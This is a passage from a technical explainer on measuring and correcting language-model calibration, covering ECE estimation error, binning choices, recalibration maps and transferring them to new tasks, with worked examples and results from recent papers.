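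Testing only on questions that an old model got wrong also makes a newer model look overconfident if the two share some mistakes. Suppose the newer model also gives every answer 80% confidence, and correctly answers 704 of the 800 questions the old model got right and 96 of the 200 it got wrong. It is calibrated on the full 1,000 questions, with 800 right, but overconfident by 32 percentage points on the 200 in the test. The very high ECEs that Wang and colleagues measured on Humanity's Last Exam probably exaggerate how overconfident commercial models would be on ordinary expert questions.

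Even a benchmark's own development and test splits can differ. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, found this in AfriSenti, a collection of tweets in African languages labeled for sentiment. They used a simple text classifier, not a language model. It produces a set of labels for each tweet, and a confidence threshold determines the set's size. They chose a threshold for each language so that the set should contain the right label 90% of the time.

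Mixing the official development and test splits and dividing them again at random gave prediction sets that contained the right label about 90% of the time. Choosing the thresholds on the original development split and testing them on the original test split lowered that share to 87.9% overall and 79.8% in Moroccan Arabic. The same comparison on a collection of African news stories showed no such drop. Comparing the official split with a random one is a simple check that anyone with both parts of a benchmark can run.

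Training on more data doesn't remove the need to measure calibration on a suitable held-out set. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured the calibration of a small classifier trained on different amounts of data. Its ECE fell from 0.096 with 10% of the data to 0.041 with 20%, but it did not fall steadily after that, and differences between training runs were about as large as differences between training set sizes. The paper recommends testing on held-out data from the setting where the classifier will be used.

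A calibration measurement applies to a model together with its prompt, temperature and scoring method. The multiple-choice tests showed that a chat template or a different way of counting the answer letters can change the same model's ECE, so a developer who changes any of these settings has to measure calibration again.

Random errors in the labels pull measured accuracy towards 50%, which tends to make a calibrated model look overconfident when its confidence is high. Suppose a marker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If a model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the marker will accept 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% of them, so the model looks overconfident by four points. At 10% confidence, the same marker accepts 14% of a calibrated model's answers, so the model looks underconfident.

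Someone who knows how often the marker accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones can recover the true accuracy: (0.86 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.90. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) estimates the labels' error rates from data and proves a bound on the resulting error in ECE. If the samples used to estimate the rates and the ECE are about the same size, the bound shrinks with sample size as fast as existing bounds for clean labels. But the formula fails if the marker's mistakes depend on the model's confidence. This can happen when one language model marks another's answers, because it may accept the falsehoods that both have learned.

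Some labels are also matters of judgement. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) compares language models' confidence in "him" or "her" with people's judgements of which pronoun fits a gender stereotype. On one of its datasets, agreement between annotators was only 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When people disagree this much, part of any measured calibration error comes from using the majority vote as the label.

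The last condition, independence, affects how precise an estimate a set of a given size can give. Suppose 500 questions come from 50 passages, ten on each, and the outcomes of questions on the same passage have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the measured accuracy is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be for unrelated questions, so the 500 questions give about the same precision as 135 independent ones. Asking each question several times has a similar effect, so the 600 replies that each model gave to ConfidenceBench's 200 questions give little more precision than one reply per question would.

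### How much error comes from chance

Even a perfect reference set is a sample. If answers in a bin are right with probability p, the accuracy among n independent answers has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the accuracy in a sample and the true value. For a bin of 50 answers, each given a probability of 80%, a calibrated model's standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. In about 95% of samples, the model's accuracy in this bin will lie between 69% and 91%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,600 answers in this bin alone.

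In an overall accuracy figure, errors above and below the truth cancel. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap before averaging, so they add up instead. The average absolute error is about 0.8 standard errors, which is 4.5 points in the bin at 80%. For a perfectly calibrated model with answers spread evenly over all levels of confidence, the average ECE is approximately

0.32 × √(number of bins / number of answers)

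With ten bins, that gives these figures:

| Answers | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model | One such model in 20 scores above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

The true ECE is zero in every row. The average measured ECE is lower for a model whose confidences are all close to 1, because its accuracy varies less from sample to sample. If it gives all 500 answers 95% confidence, the average is 0.008.

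*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the effect with simulated answers whose confidences followed the distribution from an image classifier. Each confidence was exactly the probability that the answer was correct, yet the usual ECE with 15 bins was systematically large across a million simulations of 200 answers each.

Sampling error inflates the ECE of a well-calibrated model more than that of a badly calibrated one. If a model gives 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time, a sampling error of six points makes the measured gap 24 or 36 points, depending on its direction, so the gap is still 30 on average. If the true gap is zero, the same error makes the measured gap six points in either direction. Small samples therefore understate the difference in calibration between the two models.

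Some published ECE results are within this noise. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) tested a language model on 47 trick questions with different amounts of reasoning. The ECE was 0.044 without reasoning and 0.050 with a medium amount, but the second figure had a standard deviation of 0.049 across three runs. The paper acknowledges that the two results are indistinguishable. It calls 40 to 50 responses the minimum for a stable ECE, which seems too low, since a perfectly calibrated model can have an ECE of 0.10 even with twice that many. For the 200 questions of ConfidenceBench, the formula gives a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of 0.07, and the best commercial models scored about the same. The comparison is rough because their confidences were not spread evenly, but those scores are weak evidence of miscalibration.

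### How bins distort the estimate

Using fewer bins puts more answers in each one and reduces noise, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a wide bin. Suppose half the answers in the top bin have 91% confidence and are right 98% of the time, and the other half have 99% confidence and are right 92% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so it contributes nothing to ECE even though every confidence in it is off by seven points.

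Kumar, Liang and Ma prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that, with unlimited data, grouping a model's outputs into bins never raises the measured calibration error. They tested the effect of binning on 25,000 held-out images, using an image classifier whose confidences they had already corrected. The classifier's calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins and was at least twice as high with more bins. Based on their confidence intervals, chance could not explain the increase.

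With a finite sample, noise pushes ECE up and wide bins push it down, so the reported figure can be too high or too low. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. One rule uses the cube root of the number of answers, rounded down, which gives seven bins for 500 answers and 21 for 10,000.

Bin placement also matters. Most researchers use bins of equal width, which works poorly for a chat model because its confidences cluster near 1. If 450 of 500 answers have confidence above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put those 450 in one bin and an average of five or six in each of the others. The crowded bin can hide errors, and the estimates from the sparse ones are mostly noise. Bins with equal counts would hold 50 answers each, and nine of them would cover the range above 0.9. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins had consistently lower bias for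 every binned measure they tested.

They also propose choosing the number of bins from the data, starting with two equal-count bins and adding more for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. This assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, so a dip probably means that the bins have become too small. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for all its measurements of language models. The method is a sensible default, but it would use too few bins for a model whose accuracy doesn't rise with confidence.

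These choices can affect which correction looks best, as well as the reported number. Roelofs and colleagues used different measures to pick the best of three corrections for each of ten image classifiers. The usual ECE led to the same choice as their most careful estimate for three classifiers, and their own measure did so for seven.

### Removing the bias, and measuring without bins

Since the size of the sampling error is predictable, one can subtract it. Kumar and colleagues analyse an estimator from meteorology that does this for the squared version of calibration error. For a bin with confidence c, observed accuracy a and m answers, the corrected squared gap is

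(c − a)² − a(1 − a) / (m − 1)

If a bin has 50 answers at 80% confidence and 38 are right, a is 0.76. The squared gap between 0.80 and 0.76 is 0.0016, and subtracting the correction of 0.0037 leaves −0.0021. A negative value means the gap is smaller than chance alone would usually produce. For a calibrated model, the negative and positive values roughly cancel over many bins, so the total is near zero.

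This correction reduces the number of labels needed when there are many bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the corrected estimate needs labels in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, while the uncorrected estimate needs them in proportion to the number of bins. Going from one bin to 100 therefore multiplies the labels needed by about 10 instead of 100.

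ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no equally simple correction formula. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes a numerical correction. It treats each bin's accuracy as a draw from a normal distribution around the observed value, calculates the average gap this would produce, and reduces the observed gap by the amount the average exceeds it. Roelofs and colleagues found that a debiased estimate works best for perfectly calibrated models, while their own method works better for models with realistic errors. Both beat the usual ECE, so using either one matters more than choosing between them.

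Smooth measures avoid bins. Błasiok and colleagues note that one of them, the smooth calibration error from the mathematical results above, is within constant factors of the distance between the model's predictions and the nearest perfectly calibrated ones. Fast estimators exist, but they are accurate only to within a quadratic factor, so in the worst case a true error of 0.01 could appear as something like 0.1.

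No single measure is clearly best, so a careful study reports several. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a correction for chat models and tested it with equal-width and equal-count bins, three different numbers of bins and a smooth version of ECE. The corrected models scored better than the originals on every measure. A result that held with 10 bins but vanished with 15 would deserve little trust. The Brier score is also useful because its average over a sample is an unbiased estimate of its expected value.

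### Intervals around the estimate

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score would vary with a different sample. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the reference set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After a thousand rounds, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. To compare two models, the tester should use the same questions for both in each round, as Kong and colleagues do, so that a hard sample affects both alike. If questions come in clusters, the tester should resample whole clusters.

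The bootstrap measures ECE's variation but adds to its bias. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated model with 500 answers, the average ECE is 0.045. Resampling adds about as much noise again, which raises the average bootstrap score to about 0.063. This is why Kong and colleagues warn that a bootstrap interval need not contain the original estimate. The interval will also almost never include zero, because ECE cannot be negative, so an interval above zero is not evidence of miscalibration.

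A better test simulates a calibrated model. The tester keeps the model's confidences, replaces the real outcomes with random ones (an answer at 0.8 counts as right with probability 0.8) and calculates ECE. The tester repeats this a thousand times to estimate how often a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences would have an ECE at least as high as the real model's. For the squared calibration error, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that a suitably scaled debiased estimate follows a normal distribution in large samples, which gives a confidence interval without resampling.

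### What a given number of labels can show

Sabir and colleagues measured how ECE varies with sample size for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They drew 100 random subsets of each size from 771 sentences from WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes. Any two subsets of 500 share at least 229 sentences, so their ECE values vary less than those of two independent samples would. The table's last column adjusts Sabir and colleagues' figures for this overlap.

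| Sentences | Mean ECE | Standard deviation | Adjusted for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

The ECE on all 771 sentences is 0.240. With 50 sentences, the average ECE is 0.023 too high. This bias is modest because the model is badly calibrated, and 50 labels are enough to detect miscalibration this large. But even with 500 labels for each of two models, a difference between 0.24 and 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

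Kong and colleagues asked how many labels it takes to show that a base model is better calibrated than its chat version. They drew 1,000 random subsets of each size and looked for the smallest size at which the chat model had the higher ECE in at least 97.5% of them. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and MMLU-Redux, a rechecked version of MMLU:

| Model (8B) | Test | ECE, base | ECE, chat | Labels needed |
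|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 | CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 78 |
| Ministral 3 | MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 126 |
| Qwen3 | MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 159 |
| Qwen3 | CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 197 |
| Ministral 3 | CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 750 |

On the original MMLU, between 48 and 110 labels were enough for all three models. The number of labels needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks, from 49 for a difference of 0.23 to 750 for one of 0.03. For anyone collecting new questions, 750 is too low, because the subsets came from a split with only about 1,200 questions and overlapped heavily. Adjusting for this as above gives roughly 1,900.

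Roelofs and colleagues studied the harder task of showing that a single model is miscalibrated. They simulated models with known errors and allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above ten percentage points, and detecting an error of two points took more than 10,000 answers. They measured error as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives more weight to large errors than ECE does.

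### Why proving good calibration costs so much more

Comparing average confidence with accuracy may be enough to detect a large calibration error, and it doesn't require choosing bins. Suppose 100 answers have an average confidence of 90% and 70 of them are right. A calibrated model would get 90 right on average, with a standard deviation of at most three, so 70 is more than six standard deviations too low. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it is probably well above 0.10 here.

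Certifying that the error is small means ruling out every pattern of errors that could add up to a large one, including errors at neighbouring confidence levels that cancel. Without further assumptions, no amount of data can do this. Imagine a model that never gives exactly the same confidence twice, and consider two possibilities for its answers near 80%:

- Each answer has an 80% chance of being right, so the model is calibrated.
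- The exact confidence decides the outcome. Every answer at 0.80131 would be right, every answer at 0.80132 would be wrong, and so on in no visible order, with 80% of the values being right ones.

In the second case, 80% of the values have a gap of 0.2 and 20% have a gap of 0.8, so the calibration error is 0.32. But a sample contains each value at most once, so the sample looks the same in both cases. Kumar and colleagues show formally that for any set of bins and any model with a continuous range of outputs, there is a data distribution on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

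Real models are unlikely to behave like this, but ruling it out takes an assumption about how accuracy changes with confidence. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, cite a proof that continuity is not enough, because a continuous curve can still wiggle too fast for any sample to follow. They offer two ways out for questions with two outcomes:

- **Assume a limit on the total rise and fall of accuracy.** If accuracy never falls as confidence increases, it can rise by at most 1 in total. That is enough to calculate an upper limit on the calibration error from a finite sample.
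- **Add a little random noise to every confidence before using it.** The noise mixes neighbouring values together, which smooths the curve whatever it looked like before. In three classification tasks, noise on a scale of 1/64 hardly affected AUROC.

The second method needs fewer labels, but its guarantee covers the model with the noise added, not the original. The guarantee also has to allow for sharp changes in accuracy. With noise on this scale, accuracy could still change by up to 32 points between confidences of 0.80 and 0.81.

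Certifying calibration therefore takes a very large amount of labelled data. Ciosek and colleagues report that their best method needs about ten million labelled examples to determine the calibration error to within roughly 0.01 or 0.02 (the paper gives both figures). In theory, the uncertainty shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many labels.

The ordinary binned ECE looked much more efficient in three of four simulated examples. In the fourth, its error stayed large regardless of the amount of data. A user with real data cannot tell from the ECE alone which case applies.

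Measuring calibration takes far fewer labels when a model uses only a few confidence values, because each value can be its own bin. This is often true of stated confidence, which tends to come in round numbers. If a model only ever states one of 20 percentages, about 2,400 answers at each are enough to measure its accuracy there to within two points, with 95% confidence for each percentage taken separately. That is 48,000 labels in total, which is still more than most teams can check by hand, but about 200 times fewer than ten million.

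## Correcting probabilities with held-out labels

Labelled examples can correct a model's confidence as well as measure it. The correction takes the form of a recalibration map, a function that converts each raw confidence into a new one and leaves the model itself alone. A developer with 500 labelled answers might proceed as follows:

1. Split the answers at random, 300 for fitting and 200 for testing.
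2. Find the map with the lowest loss on the 300.
3. Apply that map to the other 200 and measure calibration there.

The 200 are necessary because a map picks up chance patterns in its fitting data as well as the model's real errors. In the earlier example of twenty answers, one of the four fitted values came from only three answers.

Developers who can't set aside 200 answers can use cross-fitting. They divide the answers into five parts, fit a map on four, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until they have corrected all five parts. Each answer then gets a corrected confidence from a map fitted without its label.

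Guo and colleagues assume that the training, fitting and test examples all come from the same distribution, so a good result on the 200 test questions is evidence only about questions like the original 500.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

The two simplest maps work on the logit of a confidence s, which is the logarithm of the odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a logit back into a probability.

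Temperature scaling: g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling: g(s) = σ(a · logit(s) + b)

Fitting means choosing T, or a and b, to minimise cross-entropy on the fitting answers. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0.

A temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the letter probabilities of a reinforcement-trained model in the multiple-choice tests. With two options, a confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 and a logit of 2.94. Dividing the logit by 2.5 gives 1.18, which σ converts to a corrected confidence of 0.76. A confidence of 0.99 has a logit of 4.60, which is divided to 1.84 and gives a corrected confidence of 0.86. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same answer without the logits, for any number of options.

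Temperature scaling leaves a two-way confidence of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't turn 0.95 into 0.40, even if only 40% of such answers are right. Platt scaling can, because b shifts every logit by the same amount. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* fitted Platt maps to the probability that a Llama 3.1 chat model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct. On GSM8K, where the model got 82% right, a was 0.53 and b was 0.48. On GSMHard, a version with larger numbers, the model got 35% right, a was 0.57 and b was −1.74. A raw confidence of 0.95 becomes about 0.88 under the GSM8K map and 0.48 under the GSMHard map.

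### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning sorts the answers used for fitting into bins by confidence and replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy. It doesn't assume any particular shape for the errors, but each new value depends only on the labels in its own bin, whereas temperature scaling uses every label to fit a single number. With 500 labels split evenly into ten bins, each value would still typically be off by several percentage points.

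Isotonic regression finds the step function that fits the outcomes best among those that never decrease. Here is what it does with five answers:

| Raw confidence | Outcome | New confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Wrong | 0 |
| 0.70 | Right | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | Wrong | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | Right | 1 |
| 0.95 | Right | 1 |

The answer at 0.70 was right and the one at 0.80 was wrong, so accuracy fell as confidence rose. The method therefore pools the two and assigns both the average of their labels, 0.5. Guo and colleagues explain that the method generalises histogram binning by fitting the bin boundaries as well as the values.

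Five answers are far too few, and the map now raises any probability of 0.90 or above to 1. But its ECE on those five answers is zero, because the value of each step is the accuracy of the answers on it. The same is true with 5,000 answers, so an isotonic map's ECE on the data used to fit it is no evidence of how well the map works.

### Why an increasing map cannot improve the ranking

AUROC depends only on how a model's answers rank by confidence. A strictly increasing recalibration map preserves that ranking, so AUROC stays the same. Such a map can calibrate a model that is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, but only by giving every answer about the same confidence.

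Isotonic regression and histogram binning can change AUROC slightly, because they create ties by giving some answers the same confidence. A Platt map with a slope of zero gives every answer the same confidence, so all of them tie.

Temperature scaling with more than two options is a less obvious exception. It never changes which option ranks first, but it can change the order of confidences across questions. Suppose a model gives its top option 0.52 on one question and 0.16 to each of the other three. On another question, it gives two options 0.51 and 0.49. At a temperature of 2, the top probability falls to about 0.38 on the first question and about 0.5 on the second, which reverses their order. This can happen because the new value depends on both the original confidence and how the model divided the rest of its probability.

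### How many labels a map needs

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compares all four maps on Laya, a small model that reads a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. It uses 1,065 synthetic questions, grouped into four sets by question type and number of options, and fits each map separately to each group. The ECEs below are averages over the groups, and the held-out figures are also averaged over ten random splits of the data. The last column gives the number of labels per group that each map needed to cut the held-out error by about a third.

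| Map | ECE on fitting data | ECE on held-out data | Labels needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0 |
| Temperature | 0.074 | 0.078 | 10 |
| Platt | 0.035 | 0.046 | 20 |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.076 | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.074 | 80 |

Temperature scaling improved little beyond ten labels per group. Platt scaling outperformed it once each group had 40 labels. Isotonic regression looked perfectly calibrated on the data used to fit it, but ended up no better than temperature scaling on the remaining data.

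Fitting a single temperature to all the questions raised the ECE of the whole set from 0.073 to 0.173. Laya's confidence was 22 points too high on questions with twelve options and five points too low on the much larger group with three to five. The first group needed its temperature multiplied by 4.20 and the second by 0.75, but the shared fit multiplied both by 2.43. Cross-entropy, measured on whether the top answer was right, still fell from 0.694 to 0.660. This happened because it penalises near-certain errors heavily, and half the confidences in the twelve-option group were around 0.999 or higher. The problem is the same as with logistic regression, except that this family of maps has only one parameter.

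These questions and their labels came from a language model, and similar questions ended up on both sides of each random split. Khan and Misri therefore also held out each of their seven question sets in turn. In this test, the average ECE fell only to 0.099. Separate temperatures helped 31 of the 33 versions of the model on random splits, but only 21 when a whole set was held out.

A few labels can also improve the calibration of generated answers. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* corrected the average token probability of Llama 3.1's final answers to mathematics problems. On GSMHard, isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.622 to 0.064, and temperature scaling cut it to 0.091. Fifty labels were enough for substantial improvements on all three datasets, and the hardest dataset needed the fewest. Fitting a correction for overconfidence requires examples of errors, and twenty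 random answers contain about 13 errors on GSMHard but only three or four on GSM8K.

The paper suggests choosing fitting examples so that they include more errors. However, if half the fitting answers are wrong but only 18% of answers in real use are, the map will make the model underconfident unless the developer gives the extra errors less weight.

### Moving a map to a new task

A calibration map fitted on one task may be inaccurate on another, even though reusing it would save the expense of new labels. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one dataset generalises poorly to others, and they propose changing the model's training instead.

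Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested 1,176 such transfers using language models as judges. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and rated that answer's correctness from 0 to 1. The questions covered eight tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries and yes-or-no questions. Afrin and Shihab fitted a map on each task and applied it to the other seven, which gave 56 transfers for each pairing of a judge with an answering model. There were 21 pairings, because eight of the thirteen judges rated answers from two different models.

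A transfer counts as harmful if the map gives a worse Brier score on the new task than the raw scores do. The harm rate is the share of transfers that are harmful, however large or small the damage. These are the results for the main 448 transfers, with 95% intervals:

| Map | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | 24 labels, old task | −0.052 | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.48) |
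| Isotonic regression | 24 labels, old task | −0.078 | 0.33 (0.18 to 0.46) |
| Temperature | 24 labels, old task | −0.147 | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.26) |
| Temperature | all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.37) |
| Platt | 16 labels, new task | −0.136 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.31) |
| Temperature | 16 labels, new task | −0.171 | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.24) |

The main comparison, between a harm rate of 0.09 for a temperature fitted on sixteen labels from the new task and 0.34 for a Platt map from the old task, changes both the method and the source of the labels. Switching to labels from the new task cuts the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 with Platt scaling, but only from 0.13 to 0.09 with a temperature, and the intervals for the two temperature results overlap almost entirely. Sixteen labels from the new task clearly helped the Platt maps, but the evidence that they helped the temperatures is much weaker.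 Temperatures from the old task also did well on average, so the claim by Jin and colleagues seems too broad, at least for models that are overconfident on every task.

Platt maps probably transfer worse to a new task because the intercept b is fitted to the accuracy on the old one. In a fifth of the fits, the slope a fell almost to zero, so the map gives every answer nearly the same probability, the old task's accuracy. If that accuracy was 90% and the new task's is 30%, the Brier score on the new task is about 0.57.

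The raw scores were also so poor that any temperature would look like an improvement. Their average Brier score was 0.414, while a judge that always output 0.5 would get 0.25. The temperatures fitted on the new task lowered the average to 0.243. So most of the improvement could have come from pushing every score towards 0.5, which requires no labels.

Judges that started with lower (better) Brier scores had more room to get worse. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started at 0.299, and Platt maps fitted on an old task worsened the score in 55% of transfers to a new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Platt maps from old tasks raised its score by 0.052 on average, while maps fitted on sixteen labels from the new task lowered it by 0.052.

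Each task had 40 items, of which only 24 were left for testing, so the result of any single transfer is very noisy. A map fitted on the new task is the same whichever old task's map it is compared with, so the 448 transfers contain only 64 separate tests of such maps, and the harm rate of 0.09 is six out of 64. Afrin and Shihab's intervals allow for this, and the same comparison on answers from a second model gave 0.05 against 0.24. But the judges wrote their scores as numbers, and they were scoring another model's answers with a reference answer in view, so token probabilities could transfer better or worse than these scores did.

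The available results for token probabilities are consistent with this. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, maps fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, where the models were far more overconfident. For Llama, maps fitted on GSMHard overcorrected on GSM8K and raised the ECE by about 0.2. Applying one model's map to another could be much worse. A temperature fitted to a Qwen model on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same questions from 0.166 to 0.824. The higher value equals Llama's accuracy, which suggests that its confidence had dropped to almost zero. This can happen because the temperature spreads probability over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

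Comparing accuracy on the two tasks may not reveal a bad transfer. Afrin and Shihab found only a weak correlation (0.25) between the accuracy gap and how badly a Platt map did, with an interval that includes zero. Suppose, for example, that a judge gives half of all answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and is calibrated on the old task. On one new task nothing changes. On another, 75% of the answers given 0.25 are right, and 25% of those given 0.75 are. Accuracy is 50% on all three tasks, but the calibration error is 0 on the first new task and 0.5 on the second.

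They also derived a test that rejects a map only when its error on the new task is provably too large. Even with 1,024 labels, the test rejected just 13% of the bad maps in simulations, so the labels are better used to fit a new map.

### What unlabelled examples cannot show

Unlabelled examples from a new task are usually plentiful, even when labels are not. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on the new task using only these examples and labels from earlier tasks.

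To prove this, suppose the method can't distinguish between examples in the new task, and all of them get the same raw score. In one possible world, 25% of the answers are right, and in another, 75% are. The unlabelled data are identical in both worlds, so the method must return the same confidence q in both. Its error is |q − 0.25| in the first and |q − 0.75| in the second, so at least one error is 0.25 or more. The larger error is smallest at q = 0.5, where both errors are 0.25. If 0% of the answers are right in one world and 100% in the other, the larger error is at least 0.5.

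This result is about guarantees, so it doesn't rule out methods that usually work, but each such method must rely on some assumption about how the unseen labels behave.

Reweighting the old labels, or importance weighting, rests on the assumption that only the mix of questions has changed, while the chance of being right on any given question has not. Each old example then gets the weight

w(x) = (frequency of x in the new task) / (frequency of x in the old task)

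Under this assumption, the weighted average loss on the old examples equals the expected loss on the new task, for any map and any loss. The model described earlier gave 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and got 740 of 900 right on a common task and 60 of 100 on a rare one. If the new mix is 10% common and 90% rare, each common answer gets a weight of 1/9 and each rare one a weight of 9. The weighted accuracy is (740/9 + 60 × 9) / 1,000, or 62%, which is the right confidence for the new mix. This estimate requires no new labels, but it depends almost entirely on the 100 rare answers and is about as precise as one from 123 equally weighted answers.

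The method also needs the old examples to cover every kind of question in the new task, since no weight can make up for a kind that never appeared. It failed for this reason on Afrin and Shihab's eight tasks. A simple classifier could tell the old questions from the new ones almost perfectly by their words. Without overlap, the weights came out nearly equal, and the weighted Platt maps had the same average Brier score as the unweighted ones, 0.362.

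Their controls suggest that the procedure itself was sound. Under an artificial shift that met the assumptions, weighting cut the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. When they reversed the relation between scores and correctness, weighting made no difference.

Another correction assumes that only the share of right answers has changed, and estimates the new share from unlabelled scores. It helped in a simulation where that assumption held, but it made 49% of the 448 main real transfers worse.

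Pooling old and new labels is a compromise. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) compared old labels, new labels, reweighted old labels, and a pool of old and new labels as ways to choose the confidence threshold above which a model answers. It concludes that examples from the new task are necessary. In one of its two transfers, between sets of trivia questions, the model answered no questions under any strategy, even with new labels alone, so that case provides little evidence about transfer.

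### What can stand in for labels

Post-training often damages calibration, so Kong and colleagues use the base model to correct its own chat version. They assume that the base model is calibrated on the new questions. In their example, a reference forecaster always says 50%, while the forecaster to be corrected says 10% on half the cases and 70% on the other half, which averages 40%. If the reference is calibrated, the true average is 50%, so the second forecaster's forecasts are too low on average. The smallest change that brings their average to 50% is to raise them to 20% and 80%. This lowers the expected squared error by 0.01 for any true rates in the two halves that average 50%.

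Kong and colleagues prove that such a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when the two sets of forecasts cannot both be calibrated. But the corrected forecasts can still be miscalibrated. If the true rate is 50% in both halves, they are wrong by 30 points.

They tested the method on multiple-choice questions against a temperature fitted with labels:

| Model (8B) | Test | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, base model as reference | ECE, temperature from labels |
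|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | MMLU-Redux | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 | CommonsenseQA | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 | CommonsenseQA | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Ministral 3 | MMLU-Redux | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Ministral 3 | CommonsenseQA | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

The method cut the error by at least half in five of the six cases and by nearly half in the other. It beat the temperature fitted with labels in three of the six. It did worst with Llama, whose base model gave many answers unusually low confidence. The base models were known to be fairly well calibrated on these tests only because the tests have labels. A developer without labels can't check the base model's calibration on a new task.

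**Agreement between replies.** *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* uses whether a second reply gives the same answer as the label, instead of whether the first reply is right. The developer samples two replies to each of a few hundred unlabelled questions and fits an isotonic map from the first reply's token probability to whether the two agree. A single agreement is a very noisy sign of the model's consistency on a question, but the noise averages out over many questions with similar scores. Once the map is fitted, the developer samples only one reply per question.

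This cut the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069 across 36 combinations of reasoning models and datasets. A similar procedure with real labels reached 0.051. The method assumes that, at each level of confidence, answers are right about as often as the model repeats them. This was close to true for these models and datasets, but Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its answers on SimpleQA much more often than it was right. A map that predicted agreement perfectly would leave that model overconfident by about 36 points.

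The map doesn't always work on a new task either. When it was fitted on one mathematics dataset and applied to another, its average ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for the raw token probabilities. But fitting the map needs no labels, so a developer can refit it on questions from the new task.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a calibration map fitted on another dataset sometimes works better than one fitted on the target dataset. They fitted Platt maps on MMLU, the reading test SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, and applied each map to all three. A language model then rewrote the replies with phrases such as "probably" to match the corrected confidence, and other models rated how confident the rewritten replies sounded. On TruthfulQA, with token probabilities as the raw confidence, the TruthfulQA map cut the expected calibration error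 (ECE) of these ratings from 0.37 to 0.21, while the SQuAD map cut it to 0.14.

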